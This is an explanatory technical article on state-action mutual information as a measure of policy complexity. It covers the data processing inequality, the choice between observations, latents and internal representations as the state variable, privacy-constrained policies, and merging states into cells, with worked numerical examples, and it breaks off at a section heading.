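# How a policy's state-action mutual information depends on the state variable and the states visited

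## What state-action mutual information measures

State-action mutual information is a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly an agent's actions depend on its situation. The agent can be a person pressing keys in an experiment, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) use it to measure how complex the agent's behaviour is, and many call it policy complexity. It is zero for an agent that acts the same way in every situation and high for an agent that has a different, reliable response to each of many situations.

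The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state is a situation in which the agent has to act, and an action is one of the things it can do there. A policy is a rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. How often the states occur is a separate matter. The occupancy distribution p(s) gives the weight of each state, usually the share of its decisions that the agent makes there. Together, the policy and the occupancy distribution fix how often the agent takes each action overall:

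m(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s)

This average is the marginal action distribution.

### Entropy and divergence

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon measured information with a logarithm, partly because amounts of information then add up as engineers expect. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and N such relays, which have 2ᴺ joint positions, store N bits.

Entropy extends this count to possibilities that are not equally likely. The entropy of the agent's actions is

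H(A) = −Σₐ m(a) log₂ m(a)

and it measures how uncertain an observer is about the next action before seeing anything else. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If the agent takes one of two actions 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, and if it always takes the same action the entropy is zero. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the state. To compute it, take the entropy of π(·|s), the list of action probabilities in state s, and average over states with the weights p(s).

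The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same actions:

D(r‖q) = Σₐ r(a) log₂ [r(a)/q(a)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from q is the average number of extra bits per action needed to record actions drawn from r in a code designed for q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to an action that occurs under r.

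### The definition in two forms

The mutual information between states and actions is the drop in uncertainty about the action that comes from learning the state:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

An equivalent formula averages a divergence over states:

I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖m)

The two forms agree because the logarithm of π(a|s)/m(a) equals log₂ π(a|s) minus log₂ m(a). The average of log₂ π(a|s) is −H(A|S) and the average of log₂ m(a) is −H(A), so the difference is H(A) − H(A|S). The divergence form measures how far the agent's behaviour in each state departs from its overall behaviour.

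Either formula depends on the policy π, the state variable (the quantity used as S) and the occupancy distribution, which together determine the marginal m. The policy alone therefore does not determine the mutual information, which can change with the states visited even when π stays the same.

Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and chooses between two actions in each. It takes action 1 with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 in the second.

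| | Weight p(s) | Action 1 | Action 2 | Entropy of π(·\|s), bits | Divergence from m, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.422 |
| State 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.372 |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.397 |

The agent takes action 1 55% of the time, and the entropy of a 55/45 split is 0.993 bits. Subtracting the average remaining uncertainty, 0.595 bits, leaves I(S;A) = 0.397 bits (the last digit reflects rounding). The divergence column gives the same answer directly. With natural logarithms, the answer is 0.275 nats, since one nat is about 1.443 bits. Published figures do not always use bits. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021), for example, plots policy complexity in nats.

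### Bounds and deterministic policies

I(S;A) is never negative. It is zero exactly when the agent has the same action probabilities in every state with nonzero probability. For discrete variables, it cannot exceed the smaller of H(S) and H(A), because learning one variable can at most remove all uncertainty about the other. In the worked example, this upper bound is 0.993 bits. With continuous states and actions, I(S;A) can be infinite.

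*Dopaminergic Balance between Reward Maximization and Policy Complexity* (Parush, Tishby and Bergman, 2011) gives an example in which an agent has two actions and faces four equally likely states. Policy A always takes action 1, policy B picks an action at random in every state, and policy C takes action 1 in two of the states and action 2 in the other two. Policies A and B both have zero mutual information, although A is perfectly predictable and B is as unpredictable as two actions allow. Policy C has 1 bit. Complexity in this sense is how much the action depends on the state, not how random or predictable the actions are.

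Policy C is deterministic, meaning that the state completely determines the action. For any such policy H(A|S) = 0, so I(S;A) = H(A). With two actions, this reaches 1 bit only if the agent takes them equally often. A deterministic policy that took action 1 in three of the four states would have 0.811 bits. Using H(A) is convenient because action frequencies are much easier to tabulate than a joint distribution over states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this equality to calculate how much reward trained agents collect per bit, dividing reward over 50 simulated episodes by the entropy of the actions. The equality doesn't hold for a noisy policy, and in the worked example H(A) would overstate the information by a factor of two and a half.

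### Measuring against a fixed action distribution

The marginal m is awkward to compute in a large problem, because it is an average over every state. Many methods put some other distribution q in its place. The cost of doing so is known exactly. Write

log₂ [π(a|s)/q(a)] = log₂ [π(a|s)/m(a)] + log₂ [m(a)/q(a)]

and average both sides over states and actions. The first term on the right becomes I(S;A). The second no longer involves the state, so averaging over states leaves only the frequencies m(a), and it becomes D(m‖q). Hence, for any fixed q,

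Σₛ p(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(m‖q)

Since a divergence is never negative, the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal only when q = m. In the worked example, a uniform q gives 0.405 bits, only slightly more than the true 0.397, because the agent takes each action about equally often. A q that gives action 1 a probability of 0.8 yields 0.626 bits.

The identity also distinguishes two penalties that researchers sometimes treat as interchangeable. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, which is equivalent to penalising divergence from a uniform q. An agent with four actions that always takes the same one has a divergence of 2 bits from uniform in every state and a mutual information of zero. The maximum-entropy penalty therefore discourages this habit, while a mutual-information penalty does not.

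The MI-SARSA algorithm in Wu and Sims (2026), *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, learns q by keeping a running average of the agent's actions. It subtracts from each reward an amount proportional to log π(a|s) − log q(a). Wu and Sims report the average of that difference as the policy's complexity. This average exceeds I(S;A) by D(m‖q), so it equals I(S;A) only if q has settled on m.

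The bound needs q to be the same in every state. *Simple Sequence Priors* lets q depend on the agent's recent actions, so the average log-ratio instead bounds the information the state adds about the next action for an observer who already knows the recent ones. Suppose two states alternate strictly and the agent takes a different action in each. Then I(S;A) is 1 bit, but a prior fitted to the alternation predicts every action, so the average log-ratio is zero. This suits the paper's aim of encouraging compressible action sequences, but the average could be far too low as an estimate of I(S;A).

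### Why researchers call it complexity

Suppose one person sees the state and has to tell a second person, who cannot see it, enough to carry out the action. In the four-state example, naming the state takes 2 bits, but policy C only requires saying which pair the state belongs to, which takes 1 bit. Policies A and B require no message. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) describes a policy in these terms, as a communication channel with the state as input and the action as output. The mutual information is the channel's rate, in bits per decision.

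*Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) studies decisions that depend on messages sent over an actual communication link with a limited rate. The best policy requires a rate equal to the entropy of its actions, as expected for a deterministic policy. If the link's rate is lower, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

The rate applies only to long runs of decisions. Over many independently drawn states, and with random numbers that both people share in advance, an average of about 0.397 bits per decision is enough to reproduce the policy of the worked example, and a lower average is not. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani acknowledge that this is a difficulty for an agent whose task ends after a few steps, and suggest either restarting the task indefinitely or letting many separate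 decisions share one pool of capacity. Parush and colleagues prove only that the mutual information is a lower bound on the average length of the state description.

Some of the literature is less precise. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) appeal to Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, which is about how much information can be sent reliably through a channel that makes errors. The result that fits a policy is the reverse one, which concerns how many error-free bits are needed to imitate a noisy channel. Gershman and Lai speak of the memory required to specify a policy, but I(S;A) can be much smaller than the memory needed to store one. A table that arbitrarily assigns one of two actions to each of a thousand states takes a thousand bits to store, while I(S;A) for the same policy is at most 1 bit. The measure also doesn't count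 computation. A rule for pressing one button for prime numbers and another for the rest may take a lot of work to apply, but its I(S;A) is also at most 1 bit.

### Where the measure comes from and who uses it

Tishby and Polani trace the information-theoretic study of perception and action back to W. Ross Ashby's work in the 1950s. In the 2000s, Polani and colleagues developed a more direct predecessor, "relevant information", which is the least information about the state that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Parush and colleagues defined I(S;A) as policy complexity in a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. They derived the policy that earns the most reward for a given number of bits. It chooses an action with probability proportional to m(a) exp[βQ(s,a)], where Q(s,a) is the expected reward and β sets how much reward matters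 relative to complexity. The factor m(a) makes the agent favour actions it already takes often.

Cognitive scientists have since built a research programme called policy compression on that formula. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants' choices were biased towards the keys they used most overall, and their policy complexity fell under time pressure. Gershman and Lai found lower complexity in 49 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder than in 36 healthy controls. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, report that animals on a perceptual task earned nearly the maximum reward possible at their level of complexity. Liu and colleagues treat I(S;A) as a mental cost. Across four experiments, a quadratic cost, in which each additional bit adds more than the last, fitted best.

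In reinforcement learning, state-action mutual information is mostly used as a penalty during training. Researchers hope that an agent that uses less information about the state will ignore irrelevant detail and cope better with change. Wu and Sims tested this in two small grid worlds whose hazards moved at intervals. With a stronger penalty, reward dropped less after each change, but the final reward was also lower. (Their β multiplies the information, while β in the policy-compression papers multiplies the reward, so a high β gives a simple policy in their paper and a complex one in the others.) *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) compresses whole sequences of observations instead of single states, and uses an upper bound on the information because the exact value is hard to compute.

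These uses apply the same formula to different inputs. Liu and colleagues fixed the distribution over states by showing each of four images exactly twice in every run of eight trials. Wu and Sims averaged over the grid squares that the trained agent visited. Researchers have to make several choices before they can compute a value that is comparable with others. They first choose the state variable, because the other choices depend on it. They then decide how finely to distinguish its values and, if states or actions are continuous, how to keep the result finite and meaningful. Finally, they choose the distribution over states.

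## Choosing the state variable: observations, facts about the world, or internal representations

I(S;A) can be computed with any variable as S, but most researchers choose one of three kinds. An observation, O, is what the agent's sensors deliver at one time step, such as a camera image. An environment latent, W, is a fact about the world that the agent can learn about only through its observations, such as whether the floor ahead is wet. An internal representation, Z, is a variable that the agent computes from the observation and uses to choose the action, such as the activity of a neural network layer or an animal's percept.

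The mutual information between an agent's states and actions can depend on whether the state variable is its observations, facts about the world, or its internal representations, even when its behaviour stays the same. A short theorem orders these values and gives the differences between them.

### The data processing inequality

Random variables X, Y and V form a Markov chain, written X → Y → V, if X and V are independent given Y. Someone who already knows Y then learns nothing more about V by finding out X. The data processing inequality holds for any such chain:

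I(X;V) ≤ I(Y;V) and I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y)

Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it with the chain rule for mutual information. The proof needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information I(X;V|Y), which is the information that X still gives about V to someone who knows Y, averaged over the values of Y. The chain rule splits the information that X and Y together give about V in either order:

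I(X,Y;V) = I(Y;V) + I(X;V|Y) = I(X;V) + I(Y;V|X)

In a Markov chain I(X;V|Y) is zero, so

I(Y;V) = I(X;V) + I(Y;V|X)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X;V) ≤ I(Y;V). The definition of a chain is symmetric in its two ends, so V → Y → X is also a chain, and the same steps give I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y). The last equation is more useful than the first inequality because it gives the exact gap, I(Y;V|X). The two sides are equal only when this gap is zero, a condition that Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory, includes in the theorem.

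### From the world to the action

*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) describes an agent as part of a loop. The world affects the sensors, the sensors affect the brain or controller, and the controller acts on the world through its actuators. Given the sensor signals, the controller is causally independent of the world. For an agent without memory, a single pass through this loop is the chain W → O → A, and therefore

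I(O;A) = I(W;A) + I(O;A|W)

The mutual information between the latent W and the action A can't exceed that between the observation O and A. The difference, I(O;A|W), covers everything in the observation that affects the action but that W doesn't determine. This includes sensor errors and all the other facts about the world that the agent responds to.

The chain holds only if O includes everything that reaches the agent at that step, such as typed instructions and camera images. If the agent remembers something about W from earlier observations, the inequality can fail unless O includes that memory too.

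Computing I(W;A) means putting the latent into the formulas of the previous section, and the rule π(a|w) that goes into them is a composite:

π(a|w) = Σₒ p(o|w) π(a|o)

The factor p(o|w) describes the sensor. Replacing the camera can therefore change I(W;A) even though the agent still responds to each image as before.

The other half of the theorem, I(W;A) ≤ I(W;O), means that without memory, a policy's action can carry no more information about a latent than the observation does. If the observation carries none, the action cannot depend on the latent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) proposes estimating this limit for robots as the mutual information between a camera image and a label for whether the situation is safe. The method trains a linear classifier to obtain a lower bound on that mutual information. A high estimate shows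 that the image contains information about safety, but a low one may only mean that the classifier missed it.

### From the observation to the action

Inside the agent the chain is O → Z → A, and the same equation becomes

I(Z;A) = I(O;A) + I(Z;A|O)

This time the internal variable is nearer the action, so I(Z;A) is at least as large as I(O;A). The gap measures how much the randomness introduced between the observation and Z affects the action. If the encoder (the part of the agent that turns O into Z) is deterministic, O determines Z and the two quantities are equal.

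Many neural-network policies are deterministic until the last step, when the program samples an action from the probabilities the network computes. Every layer in such a network has the same mutual information with the action, so this quantity can't be used to rank the layers. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a random encoder, which samples Z from a distribution that depends on the input, so I(Z;A) can be larger than I(O;A).

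The mutual information also depends on what the analyst includes in the internal representation Z. If Z includes the random number that the program uses to draw the action, then Z determines the action, and I(Z;A) equals the action entropy H(A). For the two-state policy in the previous section, including that number raises the mutual information from 0.397 to 0.993 bits.

Another mistake, treating a single hidden unit as Z, can make the mutual information figure too low. The chain O → Z → A requires all of the observation's influence on the action to pass through Z, but the layer's other units also carry signals. If the unit's activity is a deterministic function of O, its mutual information with the action is at most I(O;A) and may be zero.

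### Four small cases

Suppose W is a fair binary latent variable, a sensor misreads it 10% of the time, and the agent's action copies the sensor's reading, O. The reading determines the action, and the two actions are equally common, so I(O;A) = 1 bit. Someone who knows W can predict the action with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so I(W;A) = 0.531 bits. The difference comes from the sensor's errors, which the agent copies into its actions. If the sensor misreads W only 5% of the time, I(W;A) rises to 0.714 bits, but I(O;A) is still 1 bit because the agent still copies every reading.

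If an agent ignores its sensors and acts on an internal flip of a fair coin, I(O;A) = 0, because the action is independent of the agent's surroundings. But if Z is the result of the flip, I(Z;A) = 1 bit, because the flip determines the action. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the agent responds to its surroundings.

Let the observation consist of two independent fair bits, and let the action be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the action, so each bit alone has zero mutual information with it. The pair determines the action, so I(O₁,O₂;A) = 1 bit. An analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that the agent ignores both. Adding the separate values can also overstate the total. If two sensors always show the same fair bit and the agent copies it, each sensor has 1 bit of mutual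 information with the action. These values sum to 2 bits, but the pair has only 1 bit of mutual information with the action.

The last case is about a variable that the policy never reads. An agent sorts objects by shape alone, and the objects come in two equally common shapes and two colours. The mutual information between shape and action is always 1 bit. The mutual information between colour and action depends on how often colour matches shape, where red matches round and blue matches square.

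| Colour matches shape | I(shape;A) | I(colour;A) | I(colour;A\|shape) | I(shape;A\|colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A mutual information of 0.531 bits between colour and action is therefore no evidence that the agent uses colour. The value is the same as for the faulty sensor because colour, like the latent in that example, agrees with the agent's input 90% of the time. The data processing inequality also applies here, since colour and action are independent given shape, whether or not colour causes shape.

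Conditional information can separate the two variables only if they are not perfectly correlated. In the 90% row, colour adds nothing once the shape is known, while shape adds 0.469 bits once the colour is known. In the 100% row, both conditional figures are zero. An agent that sorted by colour would produce the same data as one that sorted by shape, so no calculation on these data could distinguish them, although they would behave differently once colour and shape stopped matching.

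### A stimulus as the state: policy complexity in mice

Animal experiments have the same structure as the faulty sensor example, except that the experimenter can't see the reading. Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, trained mice to turn a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The contrast of the stripes varied at random, so some trials were easy and others were close to guesswork. Correct responses earned water, with twice as much for one side as for the other. The side with the larger reward switched every 50 to 350 trials without any signal.

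Gershman and Lak reanalysed 55 sessions of dopamine neuron recordings from five of these mice to test the idea that the brain penalises complex policies. They took the state to be the stimulus, which had nine possible values. For each trial they computed a policy cost, log[P(a|s)/P(a)], whose average is the policy complexity. They estimated both probabilities separately for each session. The mice's reward was a median of 3.1% below the maximum possible at their policy complexity. Dopamine responses to the outcome were larger after larger rewards and smaller when the policy cost was high.

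The stimulus is a fact about the screen, and a mouse has access to it only through its visual system. In the behavioural model that Lak and colleagues fitted, the mouse's internal estimate of the stimulus is drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on the true contrast. The mouse turns this estimate into a probability for each side, multiplies it by the value it has learned for that side, and chooses the side with the higher result. This choice involves no further randomness, so the model attributes inconsistent answers at low contrast to noise in the percept. The mouse's policy complexity is therefore low when measured from the stimulus, but it would equal the action entropy if measured from the percept and the learned values.

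The stimulus is still a legitimate choice, because Gershman and Lak are interested in the whole path from task to action, and they name both sensory and memory limits as reasons an animal's performance falls short. Their diagram places a compressed codeword between the stimulus and the action, and I(S;A) is a lower bound on the information that such a codeword carries about the stimulus. But the behavioural result can't show where along the path the mouse loses information, because noisy vision and a rule for choosing actions that uses little information about the stimulus can both reduce I(S;A).

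The choice of state variable matters more for the dopamine result, which depends on the pointwise mutual information between state and action on individual trials. Suppose a mouse correctly reports stripes on the right 95% of the time and chooses each side equally often overall. When it errs, the value computed from the stripes' true position is log₂(0.05/0.5), or −3.3 bits. If the mouse erred because it saw the stripes on the left, and it always responds to what it sees, the value computed from its percept is log₂(1/0.5), or +1 bit. A dopamine neuron can respond only to the signals that reach it, which don't include the stripes' true position.

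Perceptual confidence could also explain part of the effect. Lak and colleagues found that a given reward produced a smaller dopamine response when the stimulus had been easy, as their model predicts for an animal that was already confident of a reward. Policy cost computed from the stimulus is also higher on easy trials that the mouse gets right. Gershman and Lak controlled for the average reward for the chosen action given the stimulus, and dropping policy cost from their regression still made the fit clearly worse. But this control doesn't track what the mouse perceived on each trial. It is zero for every wrong choice, whereas in the model of Lak and colleagues a mouse that has misread the screen still expects some water. Policy cost may therefore reflect some of the confidence that the control misses. A regression that included an estimate of confidence on each trial would be a better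 test.

A state that contains only the stimulus also omits part of what the mice responded to. Their choices shifted towards the side with the larger reward, mainly when contrast was low, and towards the side they had just chosen if the previous success had been on a difficult trial. Suppose that at very low contrast a mouse picks the side with the larger reward 80% of the time, and that each side has the larger reward in half of the trials. Over the session, its choices at that contrast split evenly between the two sides, so these trials contribute nothing to I(S;A) when the state is the stimulus alone. If the state also includes which side currently has the larger reward, the same trials contribute 0.278 bits each.

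Studies with clearer stimuli avoid most of this. Lai and Gershman's experiments used a few different images, so the stimulus and the percept give nearly the same mutual information as long as people can tell the images apart. In Wu and Sims's simulations, the agent receives its exact grid location, so the latent and the observation are the same variable.

### A protected variable as the state

Researchers sometimes choose a latent variable because the agent should not reveal it. In *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, Cundy and Ermon (2020) consider programs whose actions are public but whose inputs include private facts, such as a scheduling system with access to employees' health information. They divide the state into a sensitive part U and a non-sensitive part X, and train the policy to earn reward while keeping I(U;A) small.

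The data processing inequality turns this penalty into a guarantee. If an adversary sees one action and guesses U, then U → A → guess is a Markov chain, so the guess can't contain more information about U than I(U;A). This holds however much computing power the adversary has, and even if the adversary knows the full policy.

Removing U from the policy's inputs would not achieve this, as the shape and colour example illustrates. Cundy and Ermon mention postcode and race as correlated variables. In one of their experiments, the policy decides which simulated households receive food assistance, with incomes modelled on 5,304 census records from Washington, D.C. The decisions of a policy that simply pays households below the poverty line carry information about race, because income and race are correlated. The constrained policy removes the mutual information between race and the decision by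 making the cut-off gradual and partly random, and the final distribution of incomes changes little.

A simpler experiment shows how much the figures for different variables can differ. A virtual assistant spends ten steps connecting its owner to websites. The sensitive variable, U, is the owner's internet address, which is one of four. Each site has four copies. The copy that matches the address gives a reward of 1 per step, and the others give 0.5. The assistant can also use a step to get a private connection, after which every copy gives 0.9. Without the penalty, it always picks the matching copy, and I(U;A) is 1.38 nats, almost exactly the 2 bits needed to identify one of four addresses. With the penalty, it gets the private connection first and then uses the same copy every time. I(U;A) falls to 0.0047 nats, and the total reward falls from 10 to about 8.1.

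The second policy still responds to its state, because it acts differently before and after the purchase. The mutual information between its action and the whole state, with all ten steps pooled, is 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of an action that occurs once in ten steps. This figure and the one for the address describe the same behaviour, but only the one for the address is relevant to privacy.

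A policy can depend on U even when I(U;A) is near zero. In the earlier example, an object's colour matches its shape 90% of the time. Suppose the agent presses one button if the two match and another if they don't. It has to look at the colour every time, yet it presses the first button for 90% of red objects and 90% of blue ones, so I(colour;A) = 0. An adversary who saw only which button was pressed would learn nothing about the colour, but one who also saw the shape could work it out with certainty. Cundy and Ermon therefore set out a series of larger quantities for stronger adversaries, up to the information that all the actions and all the non-sensitive variables together give about the whole history of U.

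An estimate of I(U;A) can also be too low, particularly when training penalises it. In a task where the agent keeps a particle near the centre of a plane, Cundy and Ermon estimated the information about one coordinate by assuming normal distributions. Training reduced this estimate to zero. A more flexible estimator showed that the true information rose again in the later steps, as the coordinate's distribution became less normal and the policy kept a kind of dependence that the penalty could not detect.

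### The whole environment as the random variable

A latent such as W varies from one decision to the next inside a single environment. It is also possible to treat the environment itself as unknown and to ask how much a policy reveals about it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, answer this for environments with n states and m actions. An environment is here a complete list of transition probabilities, giving the chance of moving from each state to each other state under each action. Before learning anything, the observer considers all such lists equally likely. The observer then learns which deterministic policy earns the most reward. The mutual information between the environment E and this optimal policy Π is

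I(E;Π) = n log m

for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

Ties between policies occur with probability zero, so the environment determines the optimal policy, and I(E;Π) equals the entropy H(Π). All mⁿ deterministic policies are equally likely to be optimal. For any two policies, we can exchange the transition probabilities of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. This turns every environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which the other is, without changing the volume of the set. H(Π) is therefore log mⁿ, or n log m.

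With 64 states and four actions, this comes to 128 bits, while I(S;A) for the same policy can't exceed 2 bits. A policy that takes the same action in every state has I(S;A) = 0, but learning that it is optimal still gives an observer the full 128 bits about the environment, because this rules out as many environments as learning that any other policy is optimal. State-action information is an average per decision over the states of one environment, whereas Harwood and colleagues count the entries in the whole policy table and average over environments.

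The value n log m also depends on the observer's prior. It holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but if almost every plausible environment favoured the same policy, learning that this policy was optimal would reveal very little. The proof assumes that the agent sees the exact state and has no memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave partial observation and memory to future work. They study how much a successful agent must know about its world, whereas I(S;A) measures how strongly behaviour varies from state to state, so neither figure can replace the other.

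### Matching the variable to the question

For a question about what the agent responds to, the state variable should be the observation, with all of the agent's inputs included together. The exclusive-or case shows why adding up separate figures for each input doesn't work. For a question about one input, the information it provides about the action given the other inputs is a better guide than the information it provides alone, unless the inputs match perfectly in the data.

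To claim that an agent tracks a fact about the world, an analyst needs a latent variable W whose true value is known on each trial. It also helps to decide whether "tracking" a fact means knowing it or acting on it. An agent may represent a fact that makes no difference to what it does, so I(W;A) is only a lower bound on I(W;Z), where Z is the agent's internal representation. Gu and colleagues build their theory on this difference. For a robot carrying an unknown load, they distinguish the information needed to identify the load from the information needed to move well, which may be less. An analyst who wants to measure what the agent knows should use I(W;Z).

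*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) counts only what an agent knows about the world beyond its current sensor readings. In the notation used here, its measure is I(W;Z|O), which *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) describes as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". This measure is zero for any agent whose internal state depends only on the current observation.

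Claims about processing inside the agent should use the internal representation as the state variable. Wu and Sims, for example, predict that an agent takes longer to act in states where its policy departs further from its usual mix of actions, such as squares next to a hazard. In their grid worlds, location works well enough as the state. For an animal with noisy senses, the prediction should use the percept, because the animal can't take longer over a difference it didn't perceive. In a network with a deterministic encoder, I(Z;A) equals I(O;A), so the analyst can use whichever variable is easier to record. With a random encoder, both are worth reporting, because the difference is the part of I(Z;A) that comes from the agent's own noise.

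Camera images and hidden layers take too many values for an analyst to count how often each one occurs with each action, so in practice the analyst must also decide which values to merge.

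## Choosing the resolution: merging states into cells

Coarse-graining means merging several states into one cell and treating the cell as the state. An analyst might replace a robot's exact position with the room it is in, or sort camera images into a hundred categories. The agent still acts on the original state, and only the analyst's description changes. By the data processing inequality, merging states can lower the mutual information with the action, even to zero, but can never raise it.

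### What merging hides

Let φ be the rule that assigns each state to a cell, so φ(S) is the cell the agent is in. The cell depends only on the state, so φ(S) → S → A is a Markov chain, and the equation behind the data processing inequality becomes

I(S;A) = I(φ(S);A) + I(S;A|φ(S))

The term I(φ(S);A) is the information between cells, which is what an analyst gets by using the cell as the state. The last term is the information within cells, or how much the exact state reveals about the action to someone who already knows the cell. This is what merging hides. Written out, it is

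I(S;A|φ(S)) = Σ꜀ p(c) Σₛ p(s|c) D(π(·|s)‖π(·|c))

Here p(c) is the share of decisions the agent makes in cell c, p(s|c) is the share of those made in state s, and π(·|c) gives the agent's overall action probabilities in the cell. Merging therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged exactly when the policy is the same in all visited states of each cell. States the agent never visits can go into any cell without affecting the result.

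Merging states into a cell c lowers the mutual information by at most p(c) log₂ k bits, where k is the number of actions and p(c) is the fraction of its decisions that the agent makes in the cell. With four actions and 1% of decisions, that is at most 0.02 bits. A distinction between states can matter to the agent even if losing it removes little information. In the grid worlds of Wu and Sims, a wrong move next to a hazard can end the episode. Merging a rarely visited square next to a hazard with its neighbours would barely change the mutual information, but an agent that couldn't tell these squares apart could lose a lot of reward.

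### The policy of a cell is a weighted average

The action probabilities of a cell are

π(a|c) = Σₛ p(s) π(a|s) / Σₛ p(s)

with both sums over the states in the cell. The weights come from the occupancy distribution, so the policy alone doesn't determine how the agent appears to behave in a cell.

Suppose there are two rooms with two states each. In room A, the agent goes left in the first state and right in the second. In room B, it does the reverse. The table shows four ways the agent might divide its time while following this policy.

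| Frequencies (A1, A2, B1, B2) | Goes left in room A | Goes left in room B | I(state;A), bits | I(room;A), bits | Hidden by merging, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 | 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

When all four states are equally frequent, the agent goes left half the time in each room, so the mutual information between room and action is zero. In the second row, the agent spends most of its time in the first state of each room. Knowing the room is then enough to predict the action with 90% accuracy, and the mutual information rises to 0.531 bits. The mutual information between state and action is 1 bit in the first three rows, because the policy is deterministic and the agent takes the two actions equally often.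 In the last row, the agent is mostly in the two states where it goes left, which lowers the state-level mutual information as well.

An analyst who recorded only rooms could also mistake this policy for a noisy one. In the second row the agent seems to make an exception one time in ten, although it always takes the same action in a given state. The remaining uncertainty at cell level, H(A|φ(S)), is the sum of the policy's real randomness, H(A|S), and the information that merging hides, and the analyst can't separate the two with data on cells alone.

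The weights also change while an agent learns. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) shows that this affects agents that see only cells. A planner who builds a simplified model of the environment has to fix the weight of each state in its cell. But as an agent learns in the real environment, its policy changes which states it visits, and this changes the apparent consequences of an action in a cell. Room-level figures from early and late in training can likewise differ even if the agent's behaviour in each state has stayed the same.

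### Choosing which states to merge

Many standard rules for merging states come from reinforcement learning, where the aim is to simplify an agent's problem without greatly reducing its reward. These rules don't always preserve I(S;A).

One rule merges states that have the same optimal action. Walsh (2026) proves in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* that this is the coarsest grouping that never changes the agent's choice. An agent that sees only the cell can take the optimal action its states share. If two states with different optimal actions shared a cell, the agent would have to act the same way in both and would be wrong in one. For an agent that always acts optimally, this grouping preserves all of I(S;A) with no more cells than there are actions.

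Merging states that share an optimal action can hide information if the policy is noisy. Suppose action 1 is optimal in two equally frequent states, but the agent takes it 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. Merging the two states into one cell reduces the mutual information between state and action from 0.091 bits to zero.

States with the same value, which is the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, can require different actions, so value alone is not enough to group them. For example, two squares at equal distances on opposite sides of a goal have the same value, but the agent has to move in opposite directions. One type of grouping in a classification by Lihong Li and colleagues, which Abel's thesis sets out, therefore requires states in a cell to share both their value and their optimal action. A stricter type requires each action to have the same expected reward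 in every state in the cell. This suits policies that calculate action probabilities from those expected rewards, because the probabilities are then the same throughout the cell.

Exact matches can be rare, so researchers often allow a tolerance. They might round expected rewards up to the next multiple of 0.1 and merge states whose rounded values agree. Suppose two actions have expected rewards of 0.52 and 0.51 in one state, and 0.51 and 0.52 in another. All four round up to 0.6, so the states share a cell. Taking the same action in both states lowers expected reward by at most 0.01 per visit. But if the agent always picks the better action and visits the two states equally often, merging them leaves out one bit of state-action mutual information for each decision in that cell.

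The reward lost by merging states also depends on how often each state occurs. In an example from Walsh, a system has 90% confidence in a conclusion, but its sources may be sound or fragile. Acting is worth 0.50 with sound sources and −0.10 with fragile ones, while checking first is worth 0.35 in either case. If the two cases are equally common, a system that sees only its confidence should always check, and it loses an average of 0.075 compared with one that can tell the cases apart. If 90% of cases have sound sources, it should always act, and the average loss is 0.045.

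Cells that seem natural to a person can be poor for the task. In one experiment in Abel's thesis, an agent had to cross a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. Merging states with similar expected rewards reduced about 200 states to about 150 on average and left learning largely unchanged. Merging each room into a single state ruined learning, since the best move varies from square to square within a room.

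### State abstraction as compression

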